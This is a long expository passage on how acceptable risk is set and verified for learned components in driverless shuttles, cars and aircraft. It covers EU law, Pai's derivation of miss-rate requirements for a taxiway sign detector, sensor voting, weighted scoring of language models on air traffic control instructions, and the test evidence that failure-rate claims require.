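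A company that follows a code or compares its design with a reference system doesn't have to choose a number for acceptable risk, because the people who wrote the code or approved the older system already made that choice. This helps with brakes and signals, but much less with a camera that watches the track for a driverless train. Established codes contain little about learned detectors, and the older train is a poor reference because it relied on a driver's eyes. The company then has to estimate the risk explicitly, which is the method that depends most on having a criterion.

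An independent body assesses whether the company has followed the procedure properly. It doesn't ask passengers whether they agree with one in a billion.

### Why measurement can't supply the limit

Every limit on risk contains a value judgement. A useful machine always carries some risk, so people who want the machine have to accept some level of it. Measurement can establish how often the machine will harm someone and what it would cost to make harm rarer, but not how much harm is too much. Somebody has to weigh the harm against the benefits, and people who agree on all the measurements can still weigh the two differently.

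HSE's limits, for example, allow workers to face ten times as much risk as the public, although a death is equally serious in either group. The usual defence is that workers are paid and know about the danger, while passers-by have no say. That is a reasonable moral argument, but nobody could have derived the factor of ten from accident statistics.

Some rules look more objective than this. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a German principle called minimum endogenous mortality, which starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children and young teenagers. It sets this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and allows a new transport system to add at most 1 in 100,000. The starting figure comes from population statistics, but the permitted increase of a twentieth is a judgment.

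Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe how the European Commission tried to avoid setting a point at which medical device manufacturers could stop reducing risk. The law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the international risk management standard treated this as roughly equivalent to ALARP. In 2010 the Commission objected, and the standard's European edition then ruled out economic considerations altogether. The bodies that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop, since one more precaution is nearly always possible. Some consultants advised clients to keep the cost-benefit analysis in a separate document.

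In practice, manufacturers could satisfy the rule by showing that their precautions matched the "state of the art", which came to mean roughly current good practice in the industry. So the attempt to remove the value judgement mostly left it to the industry and made it harder to see. Fraser and Bello y Villarino use speed limits as a comparison. Driving at five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but society has decided against it.

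### The human driver as a benchmark

The best objection to the argument above is that regulators need no new judgement, because people already live with a certain level of risk. If an automated car is no more dangerous than a human driver, nobody seems to have grounds for complaint. The objection is strong because present levels of safety can be measured. Aviation took a similar approach when it used its past accident rate as an upper limit.

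The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles come close to this approach. As adopted in 2022, Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to define their acceptance criteria taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. It gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving cars, buses and lorries in the EU. If 1,000 shuttles each ran for 3,000 hours a year, that figure would permit about three deaths every ten years. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport, which is the kind of freedom that ETSC objected to.

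"No worse than a human driver" doesn't specify which country, roads or drivers to compare against. In 2023 about 12.6 people died on the roads per billion vehicle miles in the United States, and about 5 in Great Britain. A car that only matched the American average would have about two and a half times the British death rate. Averages mix motorways with town centres, where a slow shuttle meets far more pedestrians. They also include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a benchmark based on the average driver would permit automated cars to cause as many deaths as these people do now.

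The British Parliament chose a stricter benchmark. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The phrase resembles the legal test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would. It describes how people ought to drive, so it can't be derived from accident statistics, and the Act doesn't set a figure. The government collected evidence on the safety principles in 2025 and plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 the standard is not yet used to decide which vehicles may drive themselves.

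The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules for many countries, has defined a similar phrase numerically for one situation. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and the attached guidance models how a competent and careful driver responds when another vehicle cuts in ahead. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The system should avoid any collision that the model driver could avoid.

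This is a proper criterion, but experts had to decide how quickly a careful driver reacts, and a slower model driver would have let more systems pass. UNECE has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which its working party approved in January 2026 and sent on for a vote scheduled for June. A new UN regulation enters into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind any manufacturer before 2027.

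The human benchmark is useful as a minimum and a starting point for regulators, because a machine that drives worse than the people it replaces is difficult to defend. It does not show that matching people is enough, so using the current level of safety as the limit is a choice, like any other limit. If a car with radar can detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no driver could see, a regulator has to decide whether the maker must use that ability. Demanding more than human performance may also delay a car that is already safer than human drivers, and people will die in ordinary cars in the meantime. Even if total deaths stay the same, who dies may change, for instance with fewer drivers and more pedestrians killed.

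### What EU law on AI leaves open

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop them or market them under their own name, to manage risk. The main provision, in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible through design, and control those they can't eliminate. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

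The passage doesn't say who judges whether the risk is acceptable, or by what standard. The duties fall on the provider, so it will normally judge first. Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The rule helps because a provider that has to fix its threshold in advance can't lower it after seeing a disappointing result. The rule would still permit a threshold that was too low from the start.

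Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared the drafts of the Act from 2021 to 2023. The European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and wanted experts and outside stakeholders to take part in reducing them where relevant. The final Article 9 keeps Parliament's phrase about technical feasibility, but omits "reasonably" from the test of acceptability and any mention of the stakeholders from the paragraph.

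Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one for risk management at the Commission's request, and in May 2026 they released a draft, prEN 18228, for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers "to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. It makes management responsible for the policy behind the criteria. It has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and an annex on interference with fundamental rights.

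If the draft is adopted in this form, a provider could no longer leave the criterion blank, as it is for nearly three-quarters of the measures in Rismani and colleagues' collection. That would be an improvement, because an inspector could ask for the criterion, the date the provider set it and the evidence that supports it. But the criterion can't be "objective" in the sense that the evidence determines the level, because two shuttle makers could follow the same procedure correctly and arrive at limits that differ by a factor of ten.

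These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. For systems in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment and education, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as toys and medical devices, they start a year later than planned, on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. A system put on the market before the relevant start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

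Article 9 does not apply directly to aircraft, trains or road vehicles. *Annex I* to the Act divides product laws into two sections, and products covered by Section B stay mostly under their own sector's rules. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, a law firm's edition of the Act's final provisions, lists the laws on rail interoperability, motor vehicles and civil aviation among those concerned. Under the text as amended in July 2026, only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in these products, mainly covering classification, testing in real-world conditions and amendments to the sector laws.

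Those amendments are how the AI Act eventually affects systems in a cockpit or a driver's cab. When the Commission adopts new detailed rules under the aviation law, for example, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 9. The 2026 regulation extended this duty to more parts of the aviation law. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", however, and under the regulation the sector laws are expected to include the requirements only "in due course". Machinery has moved into the same group, but for machinery the Commission must adopt matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation has no such deadline, although its safety agency, EASA, has begun to propose its own AI rules.

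The shuttle is a motor vehicle, so its makers would look first to the vehicle rules, which set an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. They would get more guidance on physical safety from these rules than from Article 9 of the AI Act. They would have less guidance on unequal miss rates for wheelchair users, because a limit on total deaths does not address them and the AI Act's requirements apply to the shuttle only indirectly.

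### Whether providers should set the level

There is a reasonable case for letting providers set the acceptable level of risk. The AI Act covers uses from exam marking to medical devices, and no single figure could suit them all. A provider usually knows its system and operating domain better than a regulator does. It can also revise a criterion as the technology improves, while a figure in legislation may take years to change. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that public and private bodies will inevitably share the work of regulation in a complex world. They also take seriously the drawbacks of excessive caution, which can keep a beneficial system off the market or make it too expensive to use.

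The main argument against letting the provider decide is that it pays for extra safety while other people suffer most of the harm. When in doubt, it therefore has a standing reason to decide in its own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google. According to the *New York Times*, Google planned in early 2023 to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept and to speed up product reviews. They accept that Google may have been too cautious before, but they object that the reason for the change was competition from OpenAI, which has no bearing on how much risk the public should accept.

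Even if every provider were scrupulous, letting providers decide how much risk is acceptable would still raise a problem of legitimacy. The Commission itself wrote in 2000 that judging an acceptable level of risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility". Pedestrians have no power over a shuttle maker comparable to voters' power to remove a government whose limits they dislike. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that courts find it difficult to weigh such interests, even with constitutional authority. It is therefore odd to expect engineers to do so before a system is in use.

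Letting standards bodies decide would only partly help. Their members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights, and civil society groups often can't afford to join their committees. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would prefer guidance from a regulator with political legitimacy and real involvement of the people affected. They also suggest ALARP as a compromise for the AI Act, because it lets providers consider cost but favours safety.

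For physical safety, the case against leaving the level of acceptable risk entirely to providers seems stronger. No single figure can fit every use the AI Act covers, but that doesn't rule out setting one for driverless shuttles. Aviation and rail authorities publish limits for one kind of product at a time, and manufacturers can still choose the design and do better than the limit. HSE does something similar with its outer limits. None of these bodies had to know more about a product than its manufacturer did in order to set a limit.

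Limits on risks to fundamental rights are harder to set. An authority has just as good a claim to set them, but nobody has an equivalent of deaths per hour for dignity or privacy, and a premature figure could do harm by making a poor measure official. For now, it may be sensible to let providers propose criteria if they publish them and the people affected can challenge them. The draft standard's requirement for explicit criteria would at least make such challenges possible.

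Even if the authorities set a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for the whole shuttle, someone would still have to decide how much of that allowance the camera system may have. The brakes, the doors and falls among standing passengers would all use up part of it too.

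## From a safety target to a requirement on a learned model

Once the camera system has its share of the limit, the shuttle's designers still have to turn deaths per hour into a miss rate they can test. Engineers have long done something similar for pumps and circuits, but they have mostly avoided it for software, which includes learned components.

### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

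An aircraft pump wears out or breaks at a more or less random time. A manufacturer with records of thousands of identical pumps can estimate how often one will fail, so aviation sets a failure probability that hardware must meet.

Software doesn't wear out. Any fault in it was there from the start, and it fails every time an input triggers that fault. Aviation therefore gives ordinary software an assurance level, from D up to A, based on how serious the consequences of a failure would be. The level sets how rigorously developers must work. Under DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines for airborne software, Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* counts 28 objectives that developers had to meet at level D, 57 at level C, 65 at level B and 66 at level A. The objectives include documenting the requirements and tracing each one to the code.

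Rushby lists these counts beside the probabilities from aviation's severity scale and asks what connects them. Level A has only one more objective than level B and requires more of the work to be checked independently, but the matching failure probability is 100 times lower. The usual answer is indirect: rigorous development gives people confidence that faults are rare, and software with few faults should seldom fail. NASA researchers later wrote out this reasoning in full in a report for the FAA, because DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the guidelines, leaves much of it implicit.

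The committee behind DO-178B considered numerical targets. Holloway (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, quotes its conclusion that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed at the level required". A manufacturer could still propose such a method and argue for it. The 2011 edition omitted that provision. Holloway, who works at NASA, thinks one could reasonably read the omission as a sign that acceptance of these methods had fallen.

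A learned component doesn't fit this division neatly. Once trained, a neural network gives the same answer to the same image every time, as ordinary software does. But rigorous development can't be expected to remove all its errors, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible image, and even a well-built detector will be wrong about some of the images it receives. The old objection to numbers is also somewhat weaker here, because a detector may miss several per cent of objects, and a team can measure that far more easily than a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

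Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calculates a failure probability for such a network by adding up the probabilities of the inputs it gets wrong. The randomness comes from the inputs, since the network itself is deterministic. Suppose a detector fails on every snow-covered sign and on nothing else. Its failure probability might be 3% at an airport in northern Norway and zero at one in Singapore. The figure therefore means little without a stated operating domain.

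Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to demand both an assurance level and a safety target for learned components. In 2025 the industry committees were still writing their guidelines, and EASA's existing guidance did not explain how to turn a safety target into a requirement on the network. Pai uses an example to show how this could be done.

### Dividing the limit

The example is a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards an area they must not enter. A network detects no-entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system then alerts the crew. The system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots still watch for signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure. FAA guidance for small aeroplanes permits minor failures at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

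The classification depends on how the detector is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar system, built to level C in a version that can warn the crew or trigger the brakes. The same detector could need level B or A if it fed a computer that steered the aircraft by itself.

To divide the limit, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down to its possible causes. When any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, its probability is roughly the sum of theirs, as long as they are small, so engineers can give each cause a share of the limit. Here the alert can go wrong if the cockpit warning system malfunctions, some other hardware fails, or the network and its surrounding software give the wrong answer.

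The learned component is allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. For an average flight of four hours, that is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the whole limit. The analysis also assumes that an aircraft passes two no-entry signs per flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one unconfirmed sign in 5,000.

Standard practice keeps software errors out of a fault tree, and Pai follows it for faults in the system's conventional software. But Pai includes the network, which departs from standard practice by treating insufficient performance much like a broken part. The network's share of the budget is also a choice. Pai takes the budget from an earlier assessment of the system by Dmitriev and colleagues, and a team with a more reliable cockpit display could have given the network a larger share.

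### From twelve images to one

The next step is to calculate how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, it rolls 46 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to detect the sign. It processes 12 images in that time.

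The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the miss rate per image, and each image is an independent trial, the probability of failure follows from the binomial formula:

P(7 or more misses) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are missed. For seven misses, it is 792. With a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add another 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target limit.

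If six misses were enough for the system to fail, the total would be about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, almost three times the component's target. So Pai requires at least six detections and a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. This leaves some margin, since the component would stay within its target up to a miss rate of 0.124.

A component that may overlook only one sign in 5,000 can therefore use a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten. The acceptable miss rate depends heavily on the number of detections needed. The table below applies the same formula to other choices. The last column gives the chance of a false alarm over 12 images, assuming an invented rate of one false detection per 100 images.

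| Detections needed, out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 11% |
| 5 | 17% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 12% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 8% | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 12 | 0.002% | 10⁻²⁴ |

A team that looked only at missed signs would choose the top row and could then use a very poor network. The crew would soon learn to ignore the alerts. Pai's derivation leaves out false alarms and objects that resemble a no-entry sign, and Pai concedes that these omissions make the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

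The choice of formula also affects the permitted miss rate. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson approximation and arrived at a permitted miss rate of 0.19, with five detections needed. With those values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

### How many test images

A network that misses 10% of the images in a test may do worse in use, simply because the test images happened to be easy. To limit this risk, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about how far the average of a sample can stray from the true value. It gives the number of independent images needed:

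n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest error the team will tolerate in the measured miss rate, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between the required 0.1 and the 0.124 at which the component reaches its target. Pai sets δ to one in 1,000, the same order of magnitude as the overall limit. The logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6, and dividing it by 2 × 0.012² gives 26,393 images after rounding up.

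If the network misses no more than 10% of these images and the error stays within the tolerance, its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. The binomial formula then gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, which is still half the target. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images to more than 105,000. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that other methods could need fewer images if their assumptions hold.

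The images also have to be independent of one another and representative of the airports where the system will operate. A team could collect 26,393 video frames in under an hour, but most would show the same few signs. If the team used one image from each approach to a sign, and each flight passed two signs, collecting that many images would take more than 13,000 flights.

### When all the images fail together

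The binomial formula applies only if the network's errors on the 12 images are independent, but the images show the same sign through the same lens and in the same light, within little more than a second. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A network that misses 10% of images, the most its requirement allows, would then cause the component to overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

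Much less correlation is enough to make the component fail its target. Suppose the images are independent for most signs, but for one sign in 1,000 conditions are so bad that the network misses every image. The overall miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%, which a tester would hardly notice. But the component now overlooks slightly more than one sign in 1,000, about five times its target. It would meet the target only if such conditions affected no more than about one sign in 6,700.

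The independence assumption also makes very strict targets look easy to reach. If the target were a million times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the share of images in which the network may miss the sign would fall only from 12.4% to about 1.6%. It is hard to believe that this reduction could turn a minor aid for pilots into something fit to prevent catastrophes.

Pai accepts that the images are correlated but replies that the formula serves only to set the requirements. To verify that the component meets them, engineers need realistic sequences of correlated images. Pai also argues that the requirements are sound because random errors lie somewhere between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a component verified to meet every requirement will meet the target.

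This works as a defence of the whole set of requirements, but only because the set includes the target itself, which is that the component shall overlook fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. Meeting the requirement on single images doesn't guarantee meeting the target, as the all-or-nothing network shows. It isn't necessary either, because a network that always missed the sign in the first three images, when it was farthest away, and always detected it in the other nine would miss 25% of images but never overlook a sign.

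The limit of 0.1 is still useful during development because a team can check it early and with little effort. Before the system enters service, however, someone has to test directly how often the component overlooks a sign, using complete image sequences from many separate approaches. Confirming a rate of one in 5,000 takes far more approaches than confirming one in ten. The tests also have to cover false alarms, and someone has to check that the mix of signs, weather and light in service still resembles the mix in the tests.

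### What the car standards leave out

Carmakers face the same problem. They can draw on ISO 26262 for faults in hardware and software, on ISO 21448 for failures in which nothing is broken, and on ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts both standards to AI. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that none of the three explains how to get from a risk limit for the car to a requirement on a learned component.

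Their framework underlies BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find. This is practical for wiring faults but not for the errors of a pedestrian detector. If a car must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, intensive testing will always turn up cases where it doesn't. The standard also takes the specification as given, so if nobody wrote that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction.

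ISO 21448 does address such shortcomings. For Level 3 and above, it suggests breaking down the vehicle's risk criterion into performance requirements that engineers can verify for each component. Werling and colleagues mainly criticize the standard for being vague about how to do this and barely mentioning the statistical methods required. ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes that the carmaker has already derived the targets for its AI component under the other two standards. A carmaker could therefore follow all three documents and still not know how to derive the required miss rate.

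BMW has an interest in presenting its own method as filling a gap, but others have found related gaps. Pai describes much the same gap in aviation. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) surveyed research, standards and regulation in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* and found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in accounting for how much a system's behaviour depends on data.

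The gap matters less when a driver is watching. A lane-keeping system, for example, can have a simple limiter that prevents it from steering violently. The driver can correct gentler mistakes, so one failure every 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and a carmaker can demonstrate that rate on the road. Pai's sign detector likewise has a lenient target because a person is also looking. At Level 3, the driver may be reading, so safety depends mostly on the cameras and other sensors.

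### Three sensors and one vote

To derive a requirement, Werling and colleagues split driving into hazardous scenarios and give each one a share of the permitted risk. In one of their examples, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. They say that they chose their numbers for clarity more than realism. The scenario occurs once every 50 hours, a collision is certain if the car doesn't react, and one collision in ten is fatal. The permitted risk is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The permitted probability that the car fails to react is then:

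10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The tables in ISO 26262 would put this scenario at level B, the second lowest of four, but wouldn't give the carmaker such a figure. The figure shows that testing alone won't be enough, because the team would have to stage the scenario about two million times without a failure, which would take far too long on a test track.

The proposed solution uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and brakes when at least two sensors detect the obstacle. Suppose that in 1,000 staged encounters the three sensors fail zero, one and two times. To allow for luck in the sample, the researchers add one to each count of failures and two to the number of trials, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail in the same encounter is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.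 Showing such a low probability by testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters, so the design cuts the testing by a factor of 100.

Even so, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is more than 20 times the permitted value. When the researchers simulate the scenario in more detail, its risk alone exceeds the limit for the entire car. In this example, they solve the problem by limiting how much faster the car may go than the neighbouring lane, because vehicles tend to push into the car's lane when the traffic beside it is at a standstill.

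Independence is again the weakest assumption. A camera, a radar and a lidar work on different physical principles, so they are less likely to fail together than 12 images from one camera. But radar and lidar can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background. If both missed one stopped vehicle in 1,000 for this reason, the vote would fail at least that often, about 90 times more often than calculated. Rain is another shared cause, because it shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the car's stopping distance.

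Aviation engineers have long known about such common causes, and the FAA's circular on system design has separate guidance on them. Learned components add a less visible one, since networks trained on the same images may share blind spots even if they run on separate computers. Werling and colleagues therefore propose separate training data for each sensor. Ullrich and colleagues report that nobody has yet established how correlated training data, or the use of several models together, affects safety.

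Werling and colleagues go further than Pai in dealing with correlation. They measure each sensor's performance within a scenario and stage experiments to find which conditions, such as speed or the angle of the stopped car, affect it. They then build these dependencies into a simulation. They also avoid classing every late detection as a miss. This would matter for the shuttle, whose designers count a pedestrian as missed if the camera system reports them at 8 metres, even though the shuttle would still brake and hit the person at about 11 km/h instead of 20 km/h.

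However, a simulation can only include dependencies that somebody has thought of, and the researchers admit that no known method guarantees a complete list of hazardous scenarios. BMW therefore monitors its cars in use. The researchers report that the system is performing as expected, but give no figures that would let outsiders check.

### Filling the shuttle's blank

The same calculation can fill the gap in the shuttle's requirement. Suppose the authorities set a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the designers give half of it to the camera system. The shuttle runs for ten hours a day, and ten people a day step into its path, which makes one an hour. As before, nine out of ten people whom the system misses get out of the way in time. Suppose also that one in 100 collisions at this speed is fatal. The permitted miss rate is then:

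(5 × 10⁻⁸) ÷ (1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁵

The camera system may miss one pedestrian in 20,000, so the figure in the blank is 99.995%. Like the target for the sign detector, this figure applies to a whole encounter with a pedestrian, so the miss rate for single images could be much higher.

The figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If only one collision in 1,000 were fatal, the system could miss one pedestrian in 2,000. If the shuttle's route ran past a school and ten times as many people stepped out, it could miss only one in 200,000. The town could collect evidence on both of these rates, but not on the limit of 10⁻⁷ or the camera's half share, which are decisions.

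### Errors with unequal consequences

The sign detector has one task, so it is reasonable to count all its misses equally. Other learned components report several things at once, and a good average can hide the error that matters most. For example, when an air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend to 24,000 feet and then contact another controller, getting the altitude right matters much more than getting the other controller's name right.

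Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested how well eight language models extract such information from 500 transcribed instructions. They asked 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to lose or misread each type of information, and turned the answers into weights. The weight is 1 for an aircraft's callsign, altitude and runway, 0.4 for a radio frequency and 0.2 for a controller's name.

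Weights alone don't solve the problem, because a model can make up for a wrong altitude by getting enough other items right. In one example, a model turns "flight level 240" into "flight level 250", an error of 1,000 feet, and still gets 0.68 out of 1 on a weighted average. The researchers therefore use a geometric score:

score = exp(Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of an item, mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, and ε is a constant, 0.00001. The score is therefore 0.00001 raised to the power of the share of the weight on items the model got wrong. The wrong altitude accounts for 32% of the weight, which lowers the score to about 0.02. In another example, the model confuses one controller with another and the score is 0.39, whereas a weighted average would be 0.92.

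OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models when given only a description of the task. It scored 0.737 on F1, which combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Its geometric score was 0.541, and it extracted everything that mattered from only 44.2% of the instructions.

The difference between 0.737 and 0.541 does not directly measure danger, because the two scores count different things and the geometric one depends on the constant ε. If ε were 0.01, the wrong altitude would score about 0.23 instead of 0.02. The researchers found that the main rankings stayed the same when they varied such choices, so the score is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model.

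A separate exercise provides better evidence for the score. Controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs were, and their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or F1 (0.44). The geometric score is still some way from matching expert judgement.

An earlier and smaller study, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), used about 1,000 real radio messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. Weighting the items by importance hardly changed the models' averages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, averaged 0.860 with weights and 0.862 without. Yet several models identified fewer than one in five runways correctly. Runways made up only 1.4% of the labelled items, so a model could get every runway wrong and still label the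 other 98.6% of items correctly.

The Changi study also shows the danger of testing a component on its own. The small model GPT-4o mini scored 0.45 on the study's risk-weighted measure when given clean transcripts, but only 0.07 when given the output of speech recognition software. A requirement on the language model alone would not have revealed this drop.

In the larger study, the researchers also tested whether models could judge the danger when a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly. GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus extracted information almost equally well, with geometric scores of 0.338 and 0.343. But GPT-4o mini underestimated the danger in 45.9% of 1,000 test cases, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus. A model can achieve a low rate of underestimation by treating harmless slips as emergencies, so that rate is not enough on its own. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B underestimated the danger in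 only 3.1% of cases but chose the right level of risk in just 24.4%.

Developers can also use the weights in training. Ordinary training raised the geometric score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.109 to 0.515. A second version, trained with heavier penalties for errors in critical items, reached 0.686. It also had a higher F1 than the ordinarily trained version, so in this case emphasising dangerous errors did not reduce general accuracy.

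Neither study sets a criterion. The weights express each item's relative importance, and a score of 0.9 doesn't correspond to any number of collisions per flight hour. To find out how good a model has to be, engineers would have to analyze a wrong altitude the way Pai analyzed a missed sign. They would start from the permitted rate of collisions and work out how often a wrong altitude could go unnoticed by both the pilot and the controller.

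## How much evidence a failure-rate claim needs

The sign detector on the taxiing aircraft may miss at most one sign in 5,000. Engineers can calculate such a limit on paper, but they need trials to show that the system meets it, and a lower limit requires more trials.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a limit with 95% confidence, a tester rules out every value of p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

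(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim that the system's failure rate is at most 1 in 100. More generally, a team that wants to support a failure-rate limit of p needs about 3/p trials, all without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to driverless cars for the American research institute RAND, counting each mile as a trial. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table lists their result with three limits from earlier sections.

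| Claim | Limit | Clean experience needed | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overlooks few signs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 approaches | 7,500 flights with two signs each |
| The shuttle misses few pedestrians | 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter | 60,000 encounters | Over 16 years for one shuttle with ten encounters a day |
| A driverless car kills no more often than US drivers | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
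| An aircraft system rarely fails catastrophically | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | The whole service life of 50 fleets of 1,000 airliners |

A team should plan for more approaches than these minimum figures. A detector that missed exactly one sign in 5,000 would have a 5% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. A detector with a tenth of that miss rate would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. After a single miss, the team would need about 23,700 approaches in total to support the same claim.

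The 95% confidence level is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence when they test components, which would cut the required distance from 275 million miles to 64 million. At 99%, it would be over 420 million. Confidence of 95% means that a system just at the limit would pass the test one time in 20, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

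Measuring a death rate takes far longer than showing that it lies below a limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many, which would take their 100 cars 400 years. A fleet with half the death rate would need to drive twice as far.

### An old result about software

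Aviation researchers made this argument about software long before anyone applied it to driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the reliability that flight-critical software needs. They also examined two possible ways around this problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but they still require too much testing. Fault-tolerant designs run several separately written versions of a program, but the reliability calculation holds only if the versions fail independently.

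*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes between achieving a very low failure rate and demonstrating it. Developers are more often limited by what they can demonstrate than by what they can achieve. A flight computer may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can show this by running it.

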